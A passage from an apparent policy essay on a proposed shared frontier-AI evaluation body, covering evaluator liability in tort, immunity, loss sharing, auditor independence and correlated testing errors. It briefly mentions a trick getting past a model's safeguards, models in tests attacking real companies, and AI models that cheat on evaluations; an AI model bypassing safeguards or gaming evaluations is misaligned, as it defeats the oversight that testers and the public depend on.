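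The exemption would cover only that study. Each developer would still have to find out whether its own model helps novices past the points where they fail. The study makes this easier because it identifies those points, but it doesn't measure any model.

A finding about one developer's model is harder to share. In the earlier example of two developers with similar reports, suppose the body found that Larch's model could not break into a test network. Rowan could not use this result in place of its own test, because its model had different training and may have different abilities. Rowan would learn much more from a bad result. If a trick got past the safeguards on Larch's model, Rowan and every other member would have a good reason to try it on their own models.

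Some models are close enough to count as equivalent. Two companies might offer the same openly available model from their own servers, with the same files, tools and safeguards. One dangerous-capability evaluation could reasonably serve both, until one company trained its copy further in programming or let it run commands. The exception for equally safe models in the EU's Code of Practice rests on a similar idea. However, proving that two different models are equally safe is considerably harder than proving that two drums contain the same solvent.

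The drug rule is therefore a better precedent than the chemical one for an ordinary frontier model, because it does not require the products to be the same. A legislature could let a developer transfer the duty to run a particular evaluation to a licensed body. The developer would file a document with the regulator describing the transferred duty. It might cover break-in tests of one version of the model, with safeguards off, a limit of 500 steps and no terminal.

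If the body's tester then left the limit at 50, the regulator would pursue the body, not the developer. If the developer gave the model a terminal before release, it would be responsible for testing the new combination, because the document did not cover it. Under the American banking approach, the developer would lose its protection if it had withheld its best tools. The hospital could still sue the developer for negligence, unless the legislature barred such claims too.

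Such a law would clarify who had to do what and give developers a stronger reason to use the body than European importers had to use monitoring organisations. It would also give developers a reason to transfer as many tasks as possible. A developer could then cut its own safety staff, leaving fewer people who could recognise a suspicious result. The legislature could limit this by naming duties that no developer may transfer, as German law does with continuous monitoring of bank customers. The release decision and the monitoring of live use are obvious candidates.

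The FRONTIER Act's assessors would also be licensed and supervised, but their approval would not give a developer the same relief. In this respect the US bill is closer to FATF's approach than to the US banking rule.

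## When the shared body itself is liable

A patient injured in the attack on the hospital may also want to sue the body whose tester left the 50-step limit on. The body neither built nor released the model, and the patient has no contract with the body. American courts have heard similar claims against a laboratory that tested fire extinguishers, a magazine that endorsed shoes and an association that set rules for blood banks.

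If the body's own tests cause harm, as when Irregular's open internet connection let models attack real companies, the victim can argue that the body helped create the danger. It is harder to sue a body that only failed to notice a danger someone else created.

### Section 324A, element by element

The main rule for such failures is section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, from the same summary of American case law that Traynor used in the car brake case. The Delaware Courts apply it, and so do California's. Advocate Magazine's *Absent a special relationship between plaintiff and defendant* lists five things that a plaintiff in California must prove:

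- The defendant undertook to provide a service to somebody else, with or without payment. A body that agrees to test a member's model has done this even if it charges nothing.
- The defendant should have recognised that the service was necessary to protect third parties. Dangerous-capability evaluations have little other purpose.
- The defendant did not use reasonable care. Forgetting to lift a step limit probably qualifies, but missing an ability that no competent tester could have found does not.
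- This carelessness led to physical harm. An injured patient meets this condition, but a hospital that lost only income does not.
- The carelessness increased the risk, or the defendant had taken over a duty that its client owed to the injured person, or somebody relied on the defendant's work.

The last element contains three alternatives, and the patient needs only one of them.

Whether the body's carelessness increased the risk depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a model released untested has a 2% chance each year of contributing to an attack on a hospital. A careful evaluation would have led the developer to fix the model and cut the chance to 0.5%, while a careless one leaves it at 2%. The body's mistake quadrupled the risk compared with a careful evaluation but didn't change it compared with no evaluation.

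Section 43 of the newer Restatement (Third), quoted in the blog post *torts inspection by liability insurer* (2014), uses the second comparison. The test is whether carelessness raised the risk "beyond that which existed without the undertaking". Under that wording, the patient would have to show that the clearance increased the risk, for example because it led the developer to cancel its own tests or release the model more widely.

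The second alternative fits a shared body better. If the developer owes the patient a duty to test its model with care, the body has agreed to perform part of that duty. In a California appeal summarised by the law firm Severson, the court held that a safety consultant hired by an employer can be liable to the workers without fully taking over the employer's safety obligations. This suggests that a shared body could be liable even though the developer still decided whether to release the model and so kept part of its duty.

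The developer's reliance on the body is enough for the third alternative, even if the patient had never heard of the body. In the earlier example of two developers with the same faulty report, Larch relied on the report, so its victims could use this alternative. Rowan already had a much worse result and knew why the body had missed it, so its victims would find it harder to prove reliance in a claim against the body. They would, however, have a stronger claim against Rowan.

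### Fire extinguishers and shoes

In January 1963, a worker at a Virginia apartment building was helping put out a fire when his colleague's extinguisher exploded and injured him. The extinguisher carried a label from Underwriters' Laboratories, a non-profit testing company sponsored by fire insurers. Under the county's fire code, officials could find an extinguisher suitable based on the laboratory's listing, and this helped the manufacturer sell it.

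The worker sued both the manufacturer and the laboratory. Judge Steel (1967), in *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation*, found no earlier decision on a testing company's liability and turned to section 324A. He thought that carelessly approving a dangerous design had "obviously increased the risk" compared with using reasonable care. He refused to dismiss the claim and held that the laboratory would be liable if the worker proved his allegations. He did not decide whether the laboratory had been careless.

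The claim in the shoe case had not reached trial either. A Californian bought shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal, slipped on her kitchen floor the same day and was badly hurt. She alleged that Hearst, the publisher, had been paid for the seal but had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp*, Ault (1969) held that a company that endorses a product for its own profit owes ordinary care to buyers who rely on the endorsement. Hearst had promised only a refund or replacement under the seal, but this did not limit what it might owe for an injury. Likewise, a shared body's contract with its members could not limit what it owes to strangers.

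The court refused to hold Hearst liable without fault. Hearst had claimed at most to have examined samples, so it should not be liable for a particular pair of shoes with a manufacturing defect. A body that examined one version of a model could make the same argument about a version the developer altered later.

*Hanberry* rests on section 311 of the Restatement, which covers careless false information. The section protects people who acted on the endorsement and people whom that action foreseeably put in danger. It too requires physical harm. According to Severson, a later plaintiff who complained that a certifier had falsely certified poultry as humanely raised could not use section 311 because nobody had been hurt. A separate rule covers financial loss, but only for a limited group that the certifier meant to inform. A hospital that bought a model because of its clearance might belong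 to that group, but one that never used the model almost certainly would not.

### The blood bank cases

The American Association of Blood Banks resembled SAFA more closely than a laboratory or a magazine does. It wrote standards for its members, inspected them and accredited them. In the early 1980s its members collected about half of America's blood. The director of a New Jersey blood centre called its standards "basically the Bible", and New Jersey accepted the association's inspection reports in place of the state's own.

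William Snyder caught HIV from a transfusion during heart surgery in New Jersey in August 1984. No direct test for the virus was available yet, but blood banks could have used a surrogate test that looked for signs of past hepatitis B, which many people at high risk of AIDS had also had. The American Association of Blood Banks declined to recommend the surrogate test. It publicly called the risk of transfusion-related AIDS remote, but the head of its committee on the subject had written privately that the most the association could do was "buy time".

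In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks*, a jury found the association negligent and 30% responsible, which made its share of Snyder's $1.35 million in damages $405,000. Pollock (1996), writing for New Jersey's Supreme Court, upheld the verdict. The association had invited blood banks, hospitals and patients to rely on it, and the danger was foreseeable even though the evidence was incomplete. The association objected that it was being punished for taking the wrong side in a scientific debate. Pollock answered that at some point an organisation knows enough that failing to act is irresponsible.

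Three years later, in *N.N.V. v. American Assn. of Blood Banks* (1999), the California Court of Appeal reached the opposite result about the same association and the same test. It held that, in setting its standards, the association owed no duty to a patient infected in December 1984, four months after Snyder, when the danger was if anything clearer. Experts had disagreed about whether surrogate testing would work, and some feared that it would attract infected people who wanted a free test. No national blood organisation or government agency had recommended it. The court worried that liability would make researchers avoid standards work or push associations into hastily adopting dubious standards.

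The two patients also had different evidence about whether the association's advice would have made a difference. Snyder's blood centre testified that it would have used any test the association recommended. The Californian could not show that the test would have excluded his donor, and his blood bank had already ignored the association's advice on another matter. Someone suing SAFA over an attack would likewise have to show that a correct result would have prevented it. This would be easier if members had agreed by contract not to release a model that failed. If SAFA only gave advice, it could argue that the developer would have released the model anyway.

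The California Court of Appeal distinguished setting standards from inspecting products. In an earlier case, *FNS Mortgage*, a court had held a plumbing association liable under section 324A for keeping a manufacturer's plastic pipes on its approved list after finding them defective. Under this distinction, SAFA would be safer from lawsuits in California if it wrote standards than if it tested models. Careful evaluators disagree about how to score an AI model that cheats, for instance, so a court might reasonably decline to punish SAFA for the scoring rule it chose. A court would have less reason to excuse SAFA for leaving a step limit at 50 when its report says 500, because that is an error rather than a disputed scientific judgment.

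### Ship inspectors

Classification societies, which inspect ships and certify that they meet technical rules, have been much harder to sue. In June 1984 the cruise ship *Sundancer* struck a rock off British Columbia. Water spread through two holes in an internal wall and through pipes that lacked valves, and the ship was a total loss. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) had certified the ship less than two weeks earlier without reporting these defects.

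In *Sundance Cruises Corporation v. the American Bureau of Shipping* (ABS), the owners sought $264 million from ABS, which had charged them $85,000. Judge Pratt (1993) rejected the claim. He thought neither side could have intended so small a fee to cover so large a risk, and that shipowners cannot treat the society's certificate as a guarantee to them that their ship is sound. A developer that sued SAFA for missing a flaw in the developer's own model would be in a similar position, but injured patients would not, because they never agreed to the fee and had no control over the model.

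In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock* (1995), cargo owners sued a classification society, though they were not its clients. The society's surveyor had let a ship with a cracked hull continue its voyage after temporary repairs, but the repairs failed and the ship sank with its cargo. The shipowner could legally limit its liability and paid about $500,000, so the cargo owners sued the society for the remaining $5.7 million or so. The House of Lords assumed that the surveyor had been careless but held, by four to one, that the society owed the cargo owners no duty of care. It reasoned that international rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, both of whom could insure, and that a claim against the society would add another layer of insurance and might make surveyors defensive.

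A commentary on Mondaq called the Lords' reasoning "disappointing or anachronistic", because the whole shipping world relies on these societies. Spain made much the same argument in an American court after the tanker *Prestige* polluted its coast in 2002, saying that coastal states cannot inspect every passing ship. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that had decided *Sundance*, acknowledged that it had not ruled in that case on claims by injured third parties who relied on a certificate. Spain lost in 2012 because it produced too little evidence that ABS was reckless. The court left open whether ABS owed coastal states any duty.

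| Case | Who sued | What the assessor had done | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hempstead* (1967) | An injured worker | Approved an extinguisher | Claim could go to trial |
| *Hanberry* (1969) | An injured buyer | Put its seal on shoes | Claim could go ahead |
| *Sundance* (1993) | The shipowner that hired the society | Certified a defective ship | Claim failed |
| *Marc Rich* (1995) | Cargo owners | Let a damaged ship sail | Claim failed |
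| *Snyder* (1996) | An infected patient | Declined to recommend a test | Association paid 30% |
| *N.N.V.* (1999) | An infected patient | Declined to recommend the same test | Claim failed |

Who was harmed explains much of this pattern. The worker, the shoe buyer and Snyder suffered bodily injury and could not have inspected the product themselves. The shipping companies lost property, which they could insure, and their contracts already divided the risk. *N.N.V.* is the exception, and the best explanation is that the association had made a disputed scientific judgement rather than a mistake in an inspection. But Snyder challenged the same judgement, so the courts in the two blood cases did disagree.

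On this pattern, patients injured because of SAFA's forgotten step limit would have a fairly strong claim in the United States. If SAFA had only set too lenient a threshold, their claim would be stronger under New Jersey's approach than under California's.

### Breast implants in Europe

European courts faced the question after a French company, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. PIP collapsed in 2010, so thousands of women had no solvent manufacturer to sue. Many instead sued TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier that had audited PIP's quality system. TÜV Rheinland was a "notified body", a private assessor that European law requires manufacturers of such devices to use.

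Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that TÜV should have made surprise visits and examined PIP's purchasing records, and that doing so would have exposed the fraud. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15, 2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that notified bodies had no general duty to do either of these things or to test the implants. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take every step necessary to find out whether it did. This resembles the red-flag rule in American securities law, except that the duty falls on the assessor instead of the company relying on the assessor's work.

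The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left each country to decide when a careless body must pay damages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later in 2017 because no one had shown that TÜV had warning signs to follow up. In 2020 it sent another claim back to a lower court, holding that a notified body's duties under the German rules on medical devices can protect patients directly and so support a claim for damages.

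French courts went further on the facts. In 2018 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned a ruling in TÜV's favour, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV had been negligent. One of the main points against TÜV was that PIP's records showed too few purchases of approved gel for the number of implants it was making.

Courts in the two countries therefore treated similar evidence differently when examining the same certifier's work at the same manufacturer. A shared AI body serving members across Europe could face the same uncertainty. It would also lack a notified body's legal role, since the AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to use a notified body. Anyone suing the shared body would have to base its duty on what it had agreed and promised to do.

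### Why FINRA is harder to sue

Hassabis modelled his proposed body on FINRA, which has a legal protection the Association of Blood Banks lacked. American courts give self-regulatory organisations absolute immunity from damages claims when they carry out regulatory functions the government has given them. An investor generally cannot sue FINRA for failing to discipline a dishonest broker, even if FINRA was careless.

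Pollock explained the basis for this when he refused the blood association immunity. He discussed a 1985 decision that protected the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which later became part of FINRA. Congress had authorised bodies like NASD to discipline their members, and the SEC supervised them. The blood association had no such mandate. State officials had used its standards but had not given it power to regulate the industry. It had also made its decision about testing in closed meetings, where members also discussed its public image and the danger of lawsuits.

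Justice Garibaldi dissented. She pointed out that government agencies had not recommended surrogate testing either, and would have been immune if Snyder had sued them. She argued that an association doing work that government would otherwise do should be liable only if it acted in bad faith. Pollock replied that this would give the association "power without responsibility".

Even a body with government authority is immune only for work done under that authority. In *Weissman v. NASD* (2007), a federal appeals court let an investor who had lost money on WorldCom shares sue NASD over advertising that had allegedly promoted the company, because advertising was not regulation. Similarly, in *Sundance*, a Bahamian statute protected ABS when it issued safety certificates for the Bahamian government, but not when it issued its private classification certificate for the same ship.

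On Pollock's reasoning, SAFA could not claim the immunity that FINRA has, because SAFA has neither a statutory mandate nor a public supervisor. This would be true even if several states came to rely on its results. Private standard-setters have no general exemption from liability, as *Hydrolevel* showed for antitrust law. Congress could grant SAFA immunity by statute, as the FRONTIER Act would for licensed IVOs. A contract to test models for a federal agency might also protect that part of SAFA's work, because courts have protected some private contractors that do such work under federal law.

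Immunity would make a shared body cheaper to run and testers easier to recruit, but it would also remove one reason to test carefully. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving auditors safe harbours only if they follow established best practice, and only if the protection does not create a "liability gap" where nobody has to pay.

### Sharing the loss

When an injured person sues both the assessor and the company it assessed, a finding against one does not release the other. The worker in *Hempstead* sued both the extinguisher's manufacturer and the laboratory, and the shoe buyer also sued the shop and the importer. In Snyder's case, the other defendants had settled or won dismissals before trial, and the jury held the association responsible only for its 30% share.

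Suppose the hospital's patients win $40 million. The jury finds the developer 70% at fault for ignoring a red flag and the body 30% at fault for its faulty test, so their shares are $28 million and $12 million. But the body has only $1 million in the bank and a $5 million insurance policy.

Who bears the missing $6 million depends on state law and on the contract. Under joint and several liability, the patients can collect the full amount from either defendant, and a defendant that pays more than its share can then demand the excess from the other (contribution). Under several liability, each defendant owes the patients only its own share. The contract may also contain an indemnity clause, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses.

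| Rule | Developer pays | Body pays | Patients lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $34 million | $6 million | Nothing |
| Several liability | $28 million | $6 million | $6 million |
| Several liability, with the developer indemnifying the body | $40 million | Nothing | Nothing |

California combines the first two rules. Each defendant can owe the patients all their medical costs and lost earnings, but only its own share of damages for pain and suffering.

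An indemnity from the body to the developer would do the developer little good. If the body promised to cover all of the developer's losses, it would owe $40 million but could still pay only $6 million. A developer with a large balance sheet is better placed to give the indemnity. Evaluators with few assets therefore have good reason to demand one from the developer before they test a frontier model, and members who want the body to be careful have a reason to exclude gross negligence from its coverage.

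The developer may also want to recover from SAFA what it has paid to the victims. *Sundance* is only partly against such a claim. The trial judge barred the owners from claiming in negligence for the ship itself, but if ABS had not been immune, he would have let them seek to recover money they had paid to injured people. A contract between SAFA and its members could settle this in advance, perhaps by capping SAFA's liability to each member at a multiple of that member's fee.

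The patients are worst off if only the body was careless, because they can then collect only $6 million of their $40 million unless the developer's duty is non-delegable.

The patients could try to collect from the members that founded the body, but members of a corporation do not normally owe its debts. American courts sometimes make an exception when the people behind a company abused its separate legal status, and starting it with far too little money for its foreseeable liabilities counts against them. But courts seldom make the exception for that reason alone.

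Requiring the body to carry enough insurance would be simpler. The premium might be high, because one faulty test could lead to claims about several members' models at once. Those claims might all have to share a single policy limit. Cover may also be hard to get. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that insurers had asked governments about excluding AI risks from their policies, and urged governments to decide quickly. If insurers were allowed to exclude those risks, members would have to put up the money themselves, through a reserve fund or a promise to cover claims that the body could not pay.

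## Funding, independence and shared errors

Members that promised to cover the body's liabilities would be paying its staff too, which might make the staff reluctant to report bad results. Members would also share the body's mistakes, as Irregular's clients did.

Judge Cote's reasoning in the WorldCom case suggests such funding is not a red flag by itself. But whether assessors are lenient toward the companies that pay them is a factual question, and some of the best evidence comes from textile factories in western India.

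### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required certain polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Yet auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), when proper measurements at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000.

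Such prices are a sign of auditor shopping, in which a company looks for the assessor most likely to approve it. They also suggest that some auditors saved money by taking no measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 240 plants kept the old system, while 233 randomly chosen plants got a new one with four changes:

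- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

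Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles from boilers, but measurements from the repeat visits showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report false compliance. The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between plants).

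The fall in pollution is less certain than the fall in false reports. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the estimated fall in pollution to 0.11. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at plants under the new one, so the new system did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this pay had its own effect.

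The regulator's willingness to act probably mattered too. In the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the plants, so a truthful report could cost a plant far more than its audit fee.

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other sectors. But the problem isn't limited to Gujarat. They cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

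### Which parts of the design SAFA would copy

SAFA would work partly like the central pool. Developers would pay SAFA instead of hiring their own testers, so no tester would depend on a single client. If SAFA also tested models itself, developers could not choose between testers.

But in Gujarat the researchers raised the money, and the plants had no control over it. SAFA's members would fund the pool themselves. If the three founders each paid a third, a founder that resigned over a bad result would take a third of the budget with it. The director would know this even if no one made a threat. Members could reduce the pressure by paying several years' fees in advance, with no refund for leaving.

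If SAFA only accredited auditors, developers could still shop among the accredited ones. To prevent this, SAFA would have to assign auditors, as the researchers did.

Published accounts of SAFA mention neither repeat tests nor pay for accuracy. Repeat tests would be the more useful addition. A 20% sample made sense for hundreds of plants, but it would cover only two models if SAFA cleared ten a year. Repeating all ten would cost $3 million to $6 million a year at the price Brundage and colleagues estimated for a basic audit, which large developers could easily afford. Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. Such a body could arrange the repeat tests.

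Paying evaluators for accuracy would be harder to copy. An inspector can check a result by taking another water sample from the same pipe, but two competent teams can disagree about what a model can do. If evaluators earned a bonus for matching a second team's answer, both teams would have a reason to use the same methods and would then tend to miss the same things.

### Chemical companies and nuclear operators

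The American chemical industry's trade association started its Responsible Care programme in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. In its early years the programme relied largely on members to report their own progress, and those that fell short faced little risk of punishment.

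In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the toxic emissions of members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with those of other chemical companies. They found no evidence that the programme had sped up members' improvement. If anything, members improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can join for the reputation and leave the costly work to others.

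Unlike the Gujarat experiment, this study was not randomised. Companies chose whether to join the association, and those that did may have differed from the rest in ways the statistics did not capture. Still, the study does not support the idea that membership alone makes a company more careful.

The nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has a better record. American utilities founded it in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Roughly every two years, a team that includes engineers from other utilities reviews each plant, and INPO grades it. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but the utilities' chief executives learn how their plants compare.

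Those executives have financial reasons to care about each other's plants. Under federal law, if the damages from an accident at a large reactor exceed its own insurance, the owners of all large reactors must contribute. The industry's mutual insurer also considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, and the NRC, the federal regulator, can shut a plant down.

INPO needed that last power at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. Joseph Rees recounts in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting it to change. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board to act, and the company's two top executives left the following year.

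Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer in the decades after INPO's founding. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules and operators gained experience. There was no comparable group of plants without INPO, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs.

SAFA's members would have fewer reasons to police each other. No law makes Google pay for an attack carried out with OpenAI's model, and no regulator has a general power to shut down AI developers like the NRC's power over nuclear plants. If members promised to cover claims that SAFA could not pay, they would share some liability, at least when SAFA's own tests were at fault. Insurers could add to the pressure by charging developers more after a bad evaluation.

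### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to certify the Boeing 737 MAX but delegated much of the work to Boeing. Selected Boeing employees checked designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing still paid and managed those employees. The House Transportation Committee's final report on the aircraft (2020) found that this created a conflict of interest. In 2013, Boeing staff had discussed presenting MCAS, the aircraft's new flight-control software, as part of an existing system, because calling it new could mean more certification work and pilot training. One of the employees acting for the FAA agreed with the plan.

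The committee also found that Boeing had withheld from the FAA the result of a simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. In a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

Boeing made its MCAS flight-control software more powerful during development. An international panel of aviation regulators reported in 2019 that different groups within the FAA had heard about different parts of the software, and that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had too few experienced engineers. The FAA had the legal power to demand more information but didn't know enough to ask the right questions.

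SAFA's permanent staff would be more independent than these Boeing employees, because they would work for a separate organisation. Staff on loan from members might not be, since an engineer whom Google lent to SAFA for six months would still depend on Google for her next promotion. SAFA could assign her only to other companies' models, much as INPO uses engineers from other utilities. She would then see competitors' secrets, so SAFA would also have to restrict what she could take back to Google.

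### Errors that every member shares

MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, took readings from one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. A single faulty sensor could therefore activate it wrongly. Relying on one evaluation body carries a similar risk, even if its staff are honest and skilled.

Suppose that 10% of new frontier models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and clears 95% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe, so 20 dangerous models and 855 safe ones pass. The chance that a model that passes is dangerous is therefore 20 / (20 + 855), or about 2.3%.

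A second evaluator of the same quality then tests the models that passed. How much this helps depends on whether its mistakes are related to the first evaluator's:

| Tests passed | Dangerous models left | Safe models left | Chance that a passing model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Two, with unrelated mistakes | 4 | 812 | 0.5% |
| Two, with half of the missed dangers hidden from both | 12 | 812 | 1.5% |
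| Two, with identical mistakes | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |

If two evaluators stop every model after 50 steps, both will miss an attack that takes 200. The second passing result adds no information about that attack, although it looks like confirmation. Hiring a second organisation may not prevent this, because it may use the same public tests or its staff may have trained at the first. A second test is most useful if its designers chose their own tasks, tools and scoring rules.

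Shared mistakes also make it more likely that many developers get a wrong answer at once. Suppose five developers each have a dangerous model, and an evaluator has a 20% chance of missing the danger in any one of them. Five separate evaluators with unrelated mistakes would miss all five only 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). If all five developers used one body, and its blind spot hid the danger in either every model or none, that body would miss all five 20% of the time. The expected number of missed models is one in both cases.

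A shared body can be safer than separate evaluators when criminals need only one dangerous model and can choose any of the five. Separate evaluators have a 67% chance of missing at least one of the five models, compared with 20% for the shared body, so the shared body would more often leave criminals without one they could use.

But separate evaluators would almost always catch at least one of the five, and that developer could warn the others. If the models had similar abilities, the others could then test again and catch what they had missed. If the evaluators shared a blind spot, one time in five nobody would have a warning to pass on. The safest arrangement would therefore combine separate tests with a quick way to share bad results. A shared body could run that warning system even if it did only part of the testing.

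### What members gain by sharing

A shared body may also be better at testing than the separate evaluators it replaces. In the example with 1,000 models, a model cleared by two evaluators with unrelated mistakes had a 0.5% chance of being dangerous. To match that while still clearing 95% of safe models, a single test would have to catch about 96% of dangerous ones. That is a large improvement on each evaluator's 80%, but a single test would also delay fewer safe models, wrongly flagging 45 of the 900 instead of about 88.

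Nobody knows whether SAFA could reach anything like 96%, because there is no complete list of dangerous models to check its results against. But people who know how to test a model for hacking or biological weapons are scarce. If five developers each hired two such experts, there might be no one at any of them who understood both computer networks and laboratory work. A shared team of ten could cover more fields and learn from every member's models.

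A single body would also make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient evaluator, as long as they could not easily leave. Comparable results would also put pressure on members. INPO's grades embarrass poor performers partly because the same organisation grades every utility. If each developer used a different evaluator, a company with a bad result could blame the test.

These gains don't require the shared body to do all the testing. It could run a common set of tests on every model and assign each developer an outside evaluator to test for the most severe risks using different methods. Experts are scarce, so it would make sense to reserve these extra tests for models that are near a threshold or have new kinds of ability.

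### SB 813's independence rules and SAFA's plans

SB 813's criteria for independent verification organisations would matter legally to SAFA only if it applied to become one, but they are useful for judging what little is public about its governance.

| What SB 813 asks of an assessor | What published accounts show about SAFA |
|---|---|
| Fees at market rates that do not depend on the result | Fee terms are not public |
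| No operational or management dependence on the company it assesses | Members' role in running it is not public |
| A way to identify and manage conflicts of interest | No published policy |
| A yearly report to the state on relevant changes in governance and funding | No known duty to report to any government |
| Possible loss of its designation if conflicts impair its independence | No public authority could remove it |

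The rule on fees would not stop auditor shopping. A developer could pay an assessor the full market rate, receive a critical report, and hire someone else the following year. The assessor would know this when writing the report. Brundage and colleagues call for standard terms of engagement that prevent such shopping, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

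SAFA might find the rule on dependence harder to satisfy. Under Hassabis's July proposal, as SiliconANGLE describes it, the private sector would supply most of the computing infrastructure and technical talent as well as money. If SAFA tested Google's models on Google's computers with engineers on loan from Google, its daily work would depend on the company it was assessing, even if its board were independent. Renting computers from a non-member company would help, though few companies have enough.

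The July proposal also seemed likely to have a public supervisor. Within days, the White House was reportedly reviewing a plan based on FINRA and developed with the Treasury Secretary's involvement, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations. Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the SEC would oversee the new body. SAFA as planned has no such supervisor, and published accounts do not show whether its board would have an independent majority.

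李 lists three people among those under discussion for senior posts: Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, a former Secretary of State. None of the three runs an AI developer. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who leads METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the US government's testing centre. The organisers had not yet approached everyone on the list.

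Barnes and Christiano have the expertise that SAFA would need, but both would need clear rules about conflicts of interest. If METR applied to SAFA for accreditation, Barnes should take no part in the decision. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between industry and auditing, which might require Christiano to leave the OpenAI Foundation's board and wait before taking the post. But applying such rules strictly to everyone would exclude many of the people who know most about testing frontier models.

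Public funding would remove the members' control over the budget. Britain announced another £120 million for its AI Security Institute in October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. But public bodies can depend on developers too. The British budget also funded a new biosecurity initiative that will receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). A publicly funded evaluator still needs developers' permission to test their models unless it has a legal right to do so.

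## Mandatory and voluntary disclosure in other industries

An evaluator's findings are useful only if they reach someone who can act on them. But a developer may have reasons to keep a bad result quiet, since the news could delay a launch, alarm customers and help future plaintiffs. Pilots, nuclear operators, chemical companies and hospitals have similar reasons not to report problems. American law requires some reports in all four fields. In aviation, nuclear power and medicine, people can also report voluntarily in return for confidentiality or immunity.

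| System | Who reports, and when | Who receives the report | Who else can see it | Protection for the reporter | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft accident reports | The aircraft's operator, immediately after an accident or listed incident | National Transportation Safety Board | The public, once the Board publishes its findings | Little, though courts cannot use the Board's conclusions in damages claims | Fines |
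| NASA's aviation reporting system | Anyone who sees a hazard or makes a mistake | NASA | The public, without names | Anonymity, and usually no fine or suspension | None, but no immunity either |
| Airline safety action programmes | Airline employees, after a mistake or hazard | A committee from the airline, the regulator and usually the union | Few others | No legal action by the regulator on accepted reports | None |
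| Nuclear event reports | The plant's operator, within 60 days of discovering a listed event | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | The public | None | Fines and other sanctions |
| Nuclear defect reports | Operators and suppliers that find a serious defect | NRC | The public, apart from trade secrets | None | Fines, including personal ones for directors |
| INPO's event reports | Nuclear plants and their staff | INPO, the industry's own institute | Other members and the NRC | Confidentiality | None in law |
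| Chemical risk reports | Companies that learn of a substantial risk | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | The public, apart from some trade secrets | None | Daily fines |
| Patient safety reports | Hospitals and clinicians, after an error or near miss | A patient safety organisation | Few others | Courts and patients' lawyers generally cannot obtain them | None |
| Clinical trial results | The trial's sponsor, usually within a year | A public registry | Everyone | None, though some sponsors can get a delay | Daily fines |

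### Aviation

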